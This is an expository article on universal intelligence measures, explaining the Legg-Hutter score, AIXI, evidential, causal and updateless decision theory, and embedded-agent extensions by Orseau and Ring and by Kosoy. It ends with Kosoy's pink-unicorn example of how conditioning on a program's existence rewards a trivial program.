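# Universal intelligence measures and the spurious correlation between a program's existence and utility

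## How a universal intelligence measure scores an agent

A universal intelligence measure is a mathematical score for an agent, meaning anything that takes in information and chooses actions. The score is the agent's average expected utility, or degree of success, across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting more. The best-known measure comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It defines what "more intelligent" means for any machine, but nobody can compute an agent's exact score.

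Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent that is outside its environment. A real agent is a program running on hardware inside the universe it acts on. The obvious way to extend the score to such an agent is to take the expected utility of the universe given that the program exists in it. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Vanessa Kosoy, who first posted as Squark, pointed out that this version gives extra weight to universes in which the program is likely to exist. A program that does nothing can therefore score well because it tends to exist in universes that have high utility for other reasons. The correlation between its existence and high utility is spurious because its existence doesn't produce the utility. This fault, and the repairs that Kosoy and others have proposed, are hard to follow without knowing the original measure and three theories of rational decision.

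### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an agent and an environment that take turns exchanging symbols. In each cycle the environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action $a$. The record of the exchange is a history:

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Nothing else about the agent affects its score, so a lookup table and a human pushing buttons would score the same if they behaved identically. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that takes the history and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed,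 and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time, and no policy does better.

Even in a single environment it takes some care to say which of two agents did better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another experiments for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles it trails by 900 to 936. The standard remedy is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per cycle, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some task always needs a longer horizon. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which builds the time preference into the environment. The value of a policy in an environment is then just its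 expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

A utility function assigns a number to a whole course of events. Total reward is one example, and Kosoy notes that the Legg-Hutter approach accommodates other utility functions just as easily.

### The universal prior

An even average over infinitely many environments is impossible, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter first restrict the class to computable environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate. These environments can still be random. For example, a very short program can assign heads a probability of one half on every coin toss, even though no program can print a typical endless sequence of tosses.

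Within that class they follow Occam's razor, the principle that among hypotheses that fit the data one should prefer the simplest. Most people who have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, and the only thing wrong with it is that it is needlessly complicated. To put a number on "complicated", Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string $x$:

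$$K(x) := \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length in bits, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while an irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's complexity, $K(\mu)$, is the complexity of its number in a systematic list of all computable environments, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies its rules. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

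This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s as a starting point for prediction. A predictor gives every hypothesis about the source of its data a weight of this kind and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the usual modern form, a mixture over all "lower-semicomputable semimeasures". These are hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. The probabilities may add up to less than 1 because a program can stop producing output. This class is somewhat wider than Legg and Hutter's, but each extra bit of description length still halves a hypothesis's weight.

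*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. The choice of reference machine can also change which environments count as simple, and therefore how some agents rank.

### The formula, and a small example

The Legg-Hutter measure multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by the weight of that environment and adds up the products:

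$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward. An agent scores high if it does well in most simple environments and tolerably in many complicated ones. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of observations, the actions that followed them, and the rewards that came next.

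A toy example with three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, shows the arithmetic. In the first, all the reward comes from outputting 0, and in the second, from outputting 1. In the third, the rewarded symbol alternates, so any constant output earns half the reward. One agent, "always 0", outputs 0 whatever it observes. The other is a learner that tries both symbols and keeps track of what works. While experimenting, it loses a tenth of the available reward in each of the first two environments and a fifth in the third.

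| Environment | Weight | "Always 0" earns | The learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward alternates | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

$$\Upsilon(\text{always 0}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac18 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5625$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{learner}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0.9 + \tfrac18 \cdot 0.8 = 0.775$$

The highest possible score here is 0.875, the sum of the weights. "Always 0" beats the learner in the environment with the largest weight, where 0 is the right answer. It loses overall because answering 0 works less well in the other environments.

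### AIXI, the highest scorer

$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is also the expected reward of an agent placed in a random environment, drawn with probabilities given by the universal prior, without being told which one it is (up to a constant, if the weights don't add up to 1). At each cycle, the highest-scoring policy multiplies the prior weight of every environment by the probability that this environment would have produced the observations and rewards so far. It then looks ahead through all possible continuations and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward under the new weights.

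Hutter had already defined an agent that works this way, called AIXI, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from his equations for it. AIXI maximises the measure, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every individual environment. Rather, no other agent earns more on average under the prior. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with a game. A questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player has learned to say "yes", but in that round the questioner shoots players who do. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say "no" and live. The sensible player still scores higher on the measure, because learning from the pattern works out better on average across environments when simple ones are given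 more weight.

Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because both depend on $K$. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. A search can keep lowering its estimate of $K$ by finding shorter programs without ever being able to certify that it has found the shortest. Even if $K$ were known, looking ahead through all continuations would be infeasible in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore treat a practical test as an approximation of the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms approximating AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, though the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for modest gains. They also list as a defect that AIXI, being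 incomputable, can't appear in any computable environment, so it has no hypothesis in which it is itself part of the world.

### The same weights for every agent

One feature of the formula is easy to pass over, and it is the one that goes missing when the agent moves inside the universe. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ depends on the environment and on nothing else. The agent's policy enters only through $V_\mu^\pi$, the reward it earns once it is there. To compare two agents, subtract:

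$$\Upsilon(\pi) - \Upsilon(\pi') = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \left( V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\pi'} \right)$$

An environment that gives both agents the same reward does not affect the difference between their scores. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, an intricate environment where the reward is maximal no matter what the agent does, so doing nothing is optimal. Adding one such environment to the toy example, with weight 1/16, raises both scores by 0.0625. "Always 0" rises from 0.5625 to 0.625 and the learner from 0.775 to 0.8375, so the gap between them remains 0.2125.

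A generous environment raises every agent's score equally. An agent can't gain by being found in good environments, because the formula doesn't include where agents are found. It scores every agent on the whole list of environments with the same weights. For "always 0" to come out ahead in the three-environment example, the first environment's weight would have to exceed nine times the second's plus three times the third's, but an agent's policy can't change the weights in the Legg-Hutter measure.

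Like any learner, AIXI revises its estimate of which environment it is in and acts on the result, but the weights in its score stay fixed.

### Expected utility and two ways of supposing

Expected utility is the average utility of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when the outcomes depend on a choice.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, lay out the disagreement in a compact model. The world has a hidden state $s$, which the agent can't see. The state may influence which action $a$ the agent takes, and state and action together settle the probabilities of the outcomes. Conditional expected utility is the expected utility on learning that the agent takes action $a$:

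$$\mathbf{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, \mathbf{E}[U \mid s, a]$$

Expected utility under intervention is the expected utility if something outside the model reaches in and sets the action to $a$:

$$\mathbf{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_s P(s)\, \mathbf{E}[U \mid s, a]$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Intervening on a variable cuts every influence on it but leaves its influence on other variables intact. An intervention on $a$ therefore provides no evidence about $s$.

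The two formulas differ in one term, $P(s \mid a)$ against $P(s)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid a) = P(s)\,\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)},$$

so conditioning moves weight towards the states in which the action was likely to happen anyway. In the Legg-Hutter measure the environment takes the place of $s$ and the policy takes the place of $a$. Since the agent comes from outside, no environment makes one policy more likely than another, $P(a \mid s)$ equals $P(a)$, and the two formulas give the same number. They come apart once the hidden state has a hand in which agent exists or what it does. Kosoy brings in decision theory at exactly this point: she treats the program itself as the decision, as if a programmer were choosing what code to put into a robot, and each decision theory then yields its own intelligence measure.

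### Evidential, causal and updateless decision theory

Two standard problems distinguish the theories, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives payoffs for both. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless in this scenario. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, because real smoking is well known to cause cancer. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the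 opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by conditional expected utility, so the best action is the one that would be the best news to learn of. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, EDT favors one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. In the smoking lesion problem, if smokers nearly always have the lesion and abstainers nearly always lack it, smoking is worth about $11,000 and abstaining about $990,000, so an evidential agent abstains. This looks like a mistake, because giving up cigarettes doesn't remove a lesion. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which says that an agent who can feel her own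 craving already has evidence of the lesion, and the act of smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the example is contrived and unfair to EDT, but they think the underlying weakness is real.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by expected utility under intervention. Smoking does not change the chance that the agent has the lesion. If that chance is one half, abstaining is worth $500,000 and smoking $501,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance is. A causal agent therefore smokes, and most people find that sensible. In Newcomb's problem, the agent likewise cannot affect what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more whatever the probability that it is full, so a causal agent takes both. She usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw her choice. Philosophers have not settled whether this counts against CDT. Everitt and colleagues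 cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus and argues that CDT is right throughout. He holds that two-boxing is correct in any set-up that could be built today, but that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and a chooser who might herself be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

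Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes the thing that the agent chooses. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009, puts the reader in the position of a decision algorithm that knows its own source code, receives an input and has to return an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the proposal as a formula. Before looking at any input, the algorithm considers every possible mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs and computes

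$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E),$$

where $E$ runs over the possible courses of events and $M(f, E)$ is the probability of each if the algorithm implements $f$. It selects the best mapping, and only then reads its input and returns whatever that mapping dictates. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's forecast depends on which mapping the algorithm implements, so the one-box mapping is worth $990,000 and wins. The lesion depends on no such thing. Its probability is the same under every mapping, and the agent smokes.

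The "updateless" part matters when the agent sees something before choosing. Suppose the second box is also transparent, and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. Evidential and causal agents who find a full box both update on what they see, reason that $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, and take both boxes, so they hardly ever find a full one. An updateless agent never revises the probabilities it started with. By those probabilities, a mapping that takes only the second box when it is full, and both boxes when it isn't, is worth $990,010, while always taking both is worth $11,000. The updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million.

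## Measures for programs that are part of the universe they act in

The Legg-Hutter measure scores a policy, an abstract rule that nothing in the environment can affect. But someone has to write a program, running it takes time and electricity, and damage to the processor can stop it or change what it does. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* lists this mismatch among the measure's faults and calls it the duality problem or anvil problem. "Duality" refers to the split between agent and universe. "Anvil" refers to the possibility that an agent like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because its model of the world can't represent that the blow would end its ability to choose.

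### What the separation leaves out

An environment in the Legg-Hutter set-up can imitate death fairly well by giving the agent zero reward forever after the anvil lands. But the policy keeps choosing actions, and no environment can replace it with a different policy. *The Problem with AIXI*, a forum dialogue, lists this immortality as one sign of the split between agent and environment, along with a lack of self-improvement and "preference solipsism", and argues that the obvious patches don't remove these problems.

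In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that the standard framework assumes an agent exists from the first step, which leaves no way to ask within the framework what produced the agent. The framework also ignores computation time, so an agent built exactly to the definition would compute forever and never act.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) uses a small game called Heating Up to show why it matters to account for the side effects of computation. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but it requires reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. A thermometer on the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, and the agent then gets 0 whichever action it takes.

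No Legg-Hutter environment can express this game, because the environment receives only the agent's actions, while the heat depends on how the agent computed them. Suppose two programs both output X, but one has the answer stored in memory and the other searches for it until the thermometer trips. They implement the same policy, so they must get the same Legg-Hutter score, even though the first wins ten prizes and the second wins none.

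Wyeth (2025) thinks the example is weak in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. A practical approximation of AIXI that controls what its hardware computes would learn that some computations lead to heat, and one that doesn't control this faces an unfair test. He proposes a version in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent didn't choose. AIXI would never learn to expect this, because it plans its own actions and doesn't predict them. In a related example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory. The robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's versions are better tests of what an agent can learn, but they don't resolve Soares's complaint about the score, which is still the same for both programs.

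Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents that stand outside their environment "dualistic" and agents that are part of it "embedded". A dualistic agent can treat the world as a function, evaluate each possible input, and pick the one with the best output. An embedded agent has no such function, because it is part of the world and the action it takes is one more fact about that world. It is then unclear what it means to compare that action with the ones it doesn't take. Scoring a program from inside the universe raises the same difficulty, except that the comparison is between whole programs instead of actions.

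### From an outside agent to a computed one

Orseau and Ring move the agent into its environment in stages. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which means the best policy among those that a given machine can run. They combine this with the Legg-Hutter measure to get an agent with a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory for its code and data. If the agent hasn't finished computing when the time runs out, the machine outputs a default action. The agent may also rewrite itself, because at each turn it outputs both an action and the policy it will use next. Computation is now limited, but the environment still can't access the agent's code.

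In the next stage, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment. The agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version will be. The environment can read and write the agent's memory directly, so the two no longer need separate channels for actions and observations. It can therefore also reward or punish particular code. Such an agent can predict that its programmers will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. The computation still runs outside the environment, on a device with unlimited computing power that returns each result instantly.

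The last stage removes that device, and the environment runs the agent. Orseau and Ring picture the universe as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent's code and gets no special treatment. There is no need to set a time limit any more, because the universe determines how much computing the program gets. The best initial program, $\pi^*$, is then

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

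$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\, \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \,\right]$$

The initial program $\pi_1$ is a string of at most $\tilde l$ bits, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of all such strings. Without the limit, the best program might be infinitely long. In practice, $\tilde l$ represents the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. For later steps, $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the universe contains at step $t$. It may be longer than $\tilde l$ bits, and it may no longer look much like a program, because the boundary between the agent and its environment can blur as soon as they interact. Orseau and Ring allow $\pi_t$ to include the whole environment from the second step on.

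The factor $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability of the contents $\pi_t$ given everything that came before. The utility $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is a number between 0 and 1 for the course of events up to step $t$. The weight $\gamma_t$ sets how much that step counts, and all the weights add up to 1. The final $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the value of everything after step $t$. Unrolling the equation gives the expected discounted utility of the whole future that follows from $\pi_1$.

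Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The initial program is a square patch of cells. Utility is 1 for as long as a pattern called the agent's "heart" survives somewhere in the patch, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best patch is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and with enough cells it may have to detect and dodge gliders. The patch doesn't need to contain a description of the utility function, and one that dodges gliders for some other reason scores just as well.

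### Where the first program comes from

The equation conditions on $\pi_1$ from the start, which raises the question of whether the program is also evidence about the universe. Orseau and Ring suggest treating $\rho$ as a universal mixture of possible environments, tilted by whatever people already know about the real one. If each environment $\nu$ in the mixture has prior weight $w(\nu)$ and assigns a probability to the entire sequence, the initial program included, then the rules of probability give

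$$\rho(\pi_2 \mid \pi_1) = \sum_{\nu} \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(\pi_1)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(\pi_1)}\; \nu(\pi_2 \mid \pi_1).$$

The fraction is the weight of $\nu$ after an update on the program's existence. If one universe is three times as likely as another to contain the program, its weight relative to the other triples before the program has done anything. On this reading, the measure is evidential. The environments could instead take $\pi_1$ as an outside input, as Legg-Hutter environments take actions. The factor $\nu(\pi_1)$ would then be absent, and the first program would not change the weights.

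Orseau and Ring don't choose between the two readings. Their equations for the earlier stages treat the agent's actions as inputs, which favours the second reading, but their remarks about programmers favour the first. They write that only whatever defines the initial program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice, but that the programmers are part of the environment too. The program is therefore ultimately a product of the universe's initial conditions, and the process that generates it resembles the one in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. They note that their framework makes it possible to discuss which environments most probably generated a given set of bits, but they leave the question unanswered.

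The search for the best program treats $\pi_1$ as a free choice, but the universe that contains the programmers already assigns it a probability. These two roles are hard to reconcile. How we interpret $\pi_1$ affects the scores, because only the evidential reading lets a program's score depend on where programs like it tend to appear.

The more common complaint about $\rho$ is that it could be almost anything. Soares says that the definition requires a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment, and so explains little about how an agent inside a universe should form those beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. In 2013, Kosoy had similarly called the framework too general unless something constrains $\rho$. Orseau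 and Ring themselves admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ".

### The quasi-Solomonoff distribution

Kosoy's constraint is knowledge of the hardware. In her 2014 follow-up post, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, she says that nobody can program a machine without at least a guess about how it works. The raw universal prior includes universes where memory registers change at random or don't exist, and no program is better than another in those universes. Kosoy therefore shifts the prior towards universes that behave as the hardware model predicts, and calls the result the quasi-Solomonoff distribution.

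She describes the universe as a sequence of states, each encoded as a whole number. A state might be the full contents of a computer and its surroundings, or the pattern of live cells in a cellular automaton. The model of how states follow one another can take several forms, and each combines with the universal prior differently.

A constraint model only specifies which changes of state are allowed. For a computer with an input register, it might let the input change arbitrarily but require the rest of the machine to follow the machine's rules. The quasi-Solomonoff distribution is the universal prior conditioned on every change up to time $t$ being allowed.

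A complete model supplies a probability for every next state given the history before it. The universe follows those probabilities until time $t$, and from then on it follows the universal prior's predictions. The model can be very detailed, and the utility function can refer to anything in it, such as the position of an object in a room. This also deals with another of Kosoy's complaints about the Legg-Hutter measure, which is that its utility depends on the agent's observations, so an agent could do well by feeding itself false ones.

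A dynamics model describes a universe's laws of motion but not its initial conditions. It gives the probability of each possible next state, given a fixed number of preceding states. Kosoy draws one history from the universal prior, uses the model to generate a second history from the same initial conditions, and conditions on the two agreeing up to time $t$.

In each case $t$ measures how much evidence there is for the model, as if someone had watched the universe follow it for $t$ steps. The universe may depart from the model afterwards, so the program still has something to learn. Kosoy claims, without proof, a further benefit: the choice of reference machine should matter less here than in the Legg-Hutter measure, because a detailed model leaves mostly long hypotheses, among which the machine has less influence.

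The 2013 definition has a sharp edge, at least for constraint models. A hypothesis that breaks the model one step before time $t$ is out, and one that breaks it a step later keeps its full weight. In 2014 Kosoy smoothed this out by giving each hypothesis $H$ the weight

$$QS(H) := 2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits, $t(H)$ is the time for which it stays compatible with the model, and $t$ is now the timescale over which one expects the model to hold. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The factor in brackets has a simple interpretation. It is the chance that $H$ passes a test of random length, if the length follows an exponential distribution with an average of $t$ steps. The 2013 version tests every hypothesis for exactly $t$ steps.

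Suppose $t$ is 100. One hypothesis takes 20 bits and breaks the model after 10 steps, and another takes 23 bits and obeys it for 300 steps. Under the universal prior the first has eight times the weight of the second. The new weights are

$$2^{-20}\left(1 - e^{-0.1}\right) \approx 2^{-20} \times 0.095$$

$$2^{-23}\left(1 - e^{-3}\right) \approx 2^{-23} \times 0.950 \approx 2^{-20} \times 0.119$$

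so the longer hypothesis now leads by about 25%. If $t$ were 5, both hypotheses would pass the test fairly easily and the shorter one would lead by a factor of nearly seven. If $t$ were 10,000, the weight would be almost proportional to the time for which a hypothesis obeys the model, and the longer one would lead by a factor of 3.7.

Kosoy argues against both extremes. An agent with unlimited confidence in the model would not need induction, and an agent with no confidence in it couldn't trust its own mind and so couldn't deduce anything. She conjectures that there is a critical value of $t$ at which an agent's knowledge becomes good enough to build on itself, and that scores change abruptly there. The model also has to allow for the machine's destruction, or a "weak anvil problem" remains. The agent can learn that it is mortal, but this discovery contradicts the terms in which its designers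 defined its preferences, and nobody can predict how it will react.

### The conditional measure

With a distribution over entire histories, Kosoy can score a program without placing anything outside the universe. A rule $q$ reads the program off the state at time $t$, for example by listing the contents of a robot's memory. The conditional measure, $I_{EDT}$, is the expected utility of the universe given that this reading yields $Q$:

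$$I_{EDT}(Q) := \mathbf{E}_{QS}\left[\, U \mid q(\upsilon_t) = Q \,\right]$$

Here $\upsilon_t$ is the state of the universe at time $t$, and $U$ is the utility of its whole history. In the 2013 version, $t$ is both the end of the period in which the model holds and the time when one looks for the program. The subscript stands for evidential decision theory, with the program as the decision. Kosoy suggests that the decision-maker could be a programmer or natural selection, with human DNA as the program in the latter case.

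Splitting the expectation by hypothesis shows the family resemblance to the Legg-Hutter score:

$$I_{EDT}(Q) = \sum_H QS(H \mid Q)\; \mathbf{E}_H\left[\, U \mid Q \,\right]$$

Legg and Hutter's measure and the measure for embedded programs are both weighted averages over computable worlds. Legg and Hutter could plug any policy into any environment because their environments leave the agent's actions unspecified. A complete universe already includes every program in it, so a policy can't be plugged in the same way. Conditioning on a fact about the universe, such as that it contains a given program, is the standard way to single out the histories in which the fact holds. It uses only probabilities that the distribution already supplies, so it requires no account of what would have happened if the universe had contained a different program.

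The formula also accounts for effects that the separation between agent and environment left out. In the Heating Up game, the program with the stored answer gets credit for ten prizes, and the one that overheats gets nothing. A program that lets an anvil fall on its processor gets the utility of a universe in which that happened. But the weights are independent of the agent, as Legg and Hutter's are, only if $Q$ has the same probability under every hypothesis, which it generally doesn't. Kosoy herself rejected $I_{EDT}$ because it gives more weight to universes in which $Q$ is likely.

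A smaller difficulty is that the score is defined only for programs with a nonzero probability of existing. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for an agent that knows which action it will take. To calculate the expected utility of any other action, the agent must condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. A deterministic complete model that includes the programmer would fix which program is in the robot's memory at time $t$, leaving $I_{EDT}$ undefined for all other programs. A constraint model that leaves the initial contents of the memory open avoids this.

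### Which universes contain a given program

Conditioning on a program requires recognising it, and Soares treats how to do so as one of at least three open questions for any theory of learning from inside a universe. Testing an algorithm in every computable environment makes no sense, because almost none of them contain it. The natural remedy is to use only environments that "embed" the algorithm, but Soares reports that intuitions about embedding have been hard to formalise. Our universe may also not be computable. Physics looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, so a definition shouldn't assume that today's theories are final.

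He also asks what should count as success. An agent inside the world could build new sensors or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and anyone defining a prediction score would have to decide whether to reward that. The remaining question is how to weight the possible universes. Simpler ones should presumably count for more, but simplicity may be harder to define over a set of "possible realities" than over programs that print sequences of bits.

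Kosoy's construction settles these questions largely by stipulation. A universe contains $Q$ if its state, read according to the hardware model, has $Q$ in the right place. Success is the utility of the whole history, so a new sensor counts only through its effects. The weights come from description length and agreement with the model. Because $t$ is finite, the true laws of physics keep some weight even if the model turns out to be wrong later, which partly addresses Soares's worry about surprises. But if the true laws depart from the model very early, the 2014 formula gives them very little weight. The construction also lacks a general account of what it means for a universe to embed an algorithm. The same algorithm running on hardware that the model doesn't describe wouldn't count as $Q$.

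### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that applies the same kind of conditioning to each action. Ordinary AIXI uses hypotheses that predict percepts (observations and rewards) when given its actions as inputs. "Joint AIXI" uses the universal prior over the entire record, so its hypotheses have to predict the actions as well. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ the action under consideration, hypothesis $\nu_i$ with prior weight $w_i$ gets the weight

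$$w_i(h a) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h a)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(h a)}.$$

Hypotheses gain weight if they made the action likely, just as universes gain weight in $I_{EDT}$ if they make $Q$ likely. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory.

They then find that such an agent can fail to learn how the world works, even in a very easy case. In their example the reward copies the action, so 1 earns 1 and 0 earns 0. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. Under ordinary AIXI's distribution, that probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions.

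The failure is only limited evidence against evidential reasoning. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol so that they always add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment of this kind, even if an adversary picks the actions. This agent still treats actions as evidence, so doing so can't be the whole cause of the failure. The sequence that causes the failure is also uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose it. It is unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments, or what rescaling achieves when the environment is random.

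These results arise because AIXI is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes its own actions correctly. Wyeth reports that this can be solved with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. With the oracle, the agent's hypotheses can include one that describes the agent. Kosoy's measure avoids the problem because $Q$ is a finite string and the universe does the computing.

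Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use reflective oracles, but regard the evidence in an agent's own actions as a strength. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When two identical copies of such an agent play, each predicts that the other will choose as it does, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe full of similar agents has a shorter description than one full of different agents. If that is right, a score that ignored everything a program's existence indicates about its universe would also discard true information, such as the presence of other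 copies.

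## How a trivial program earns a high score from the worlds in which it exists

In April 2013, Kosoy followed *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* with an example of the fault in $I_{EDT}$. In the example, some universe contains pink unicorns that are obsessed with one particular program $Q$, so $Q$ is very likely to exist wherever there are unicorns. Unicorns yield very high utility, while $Q$ itself yields little. $I_{EDT}(Q)$ might then be high even though $Q$ has few of the attributes people associate with intelligence.

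Let $Q$ be a trivial program that always outputs 0, and suppose the unicorns load it into every robot they come across before time $t$. Finding $Q$ in a robot's memory is then good evidence that unicorns exist. The unicorns cause both the program's presence and the high utility, just as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem causes both the smoking and the cancer. The program would deserve credit for the unicorns if they came into being only because $Q$ was in the robot, but in Kosoy's example they existed before $Q$ was loaded.

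### The argument, premise by premise

1. The utility function rates the whole history of the universe, including parts that the program can't affect.
2. Hypotheses about the universe disagree about how likely $Q$ is to be in the robot's memory at time $t$.
3. Conditioning on $Q$ multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it gives to $Q$.
4. Some of the hypotheses that gain weight in this way have high utility whatever $Q$ does.
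5. So $I_{EDT}(Q)$ can be high even if $Q$ contributes nothing to utility.
6. A measure of intelligence should credit a program only with what it does.

If all of this is right, $I_{EDT}$ isn't a measure of intelligence.

Premise 1 still holds if we count only the utility that accrues after time $t$, because the unicorns are still alive then. Premise 3 is Bayes' rule. Premise 2 is compatible with the quasi-Solomonoff distribution, which favours universes that fit a model of the robot's hardware. Such a model describes how memory behaves but can leave open how its contents get there, so unicorns could type $Q$ in at the keyboard without violating it.

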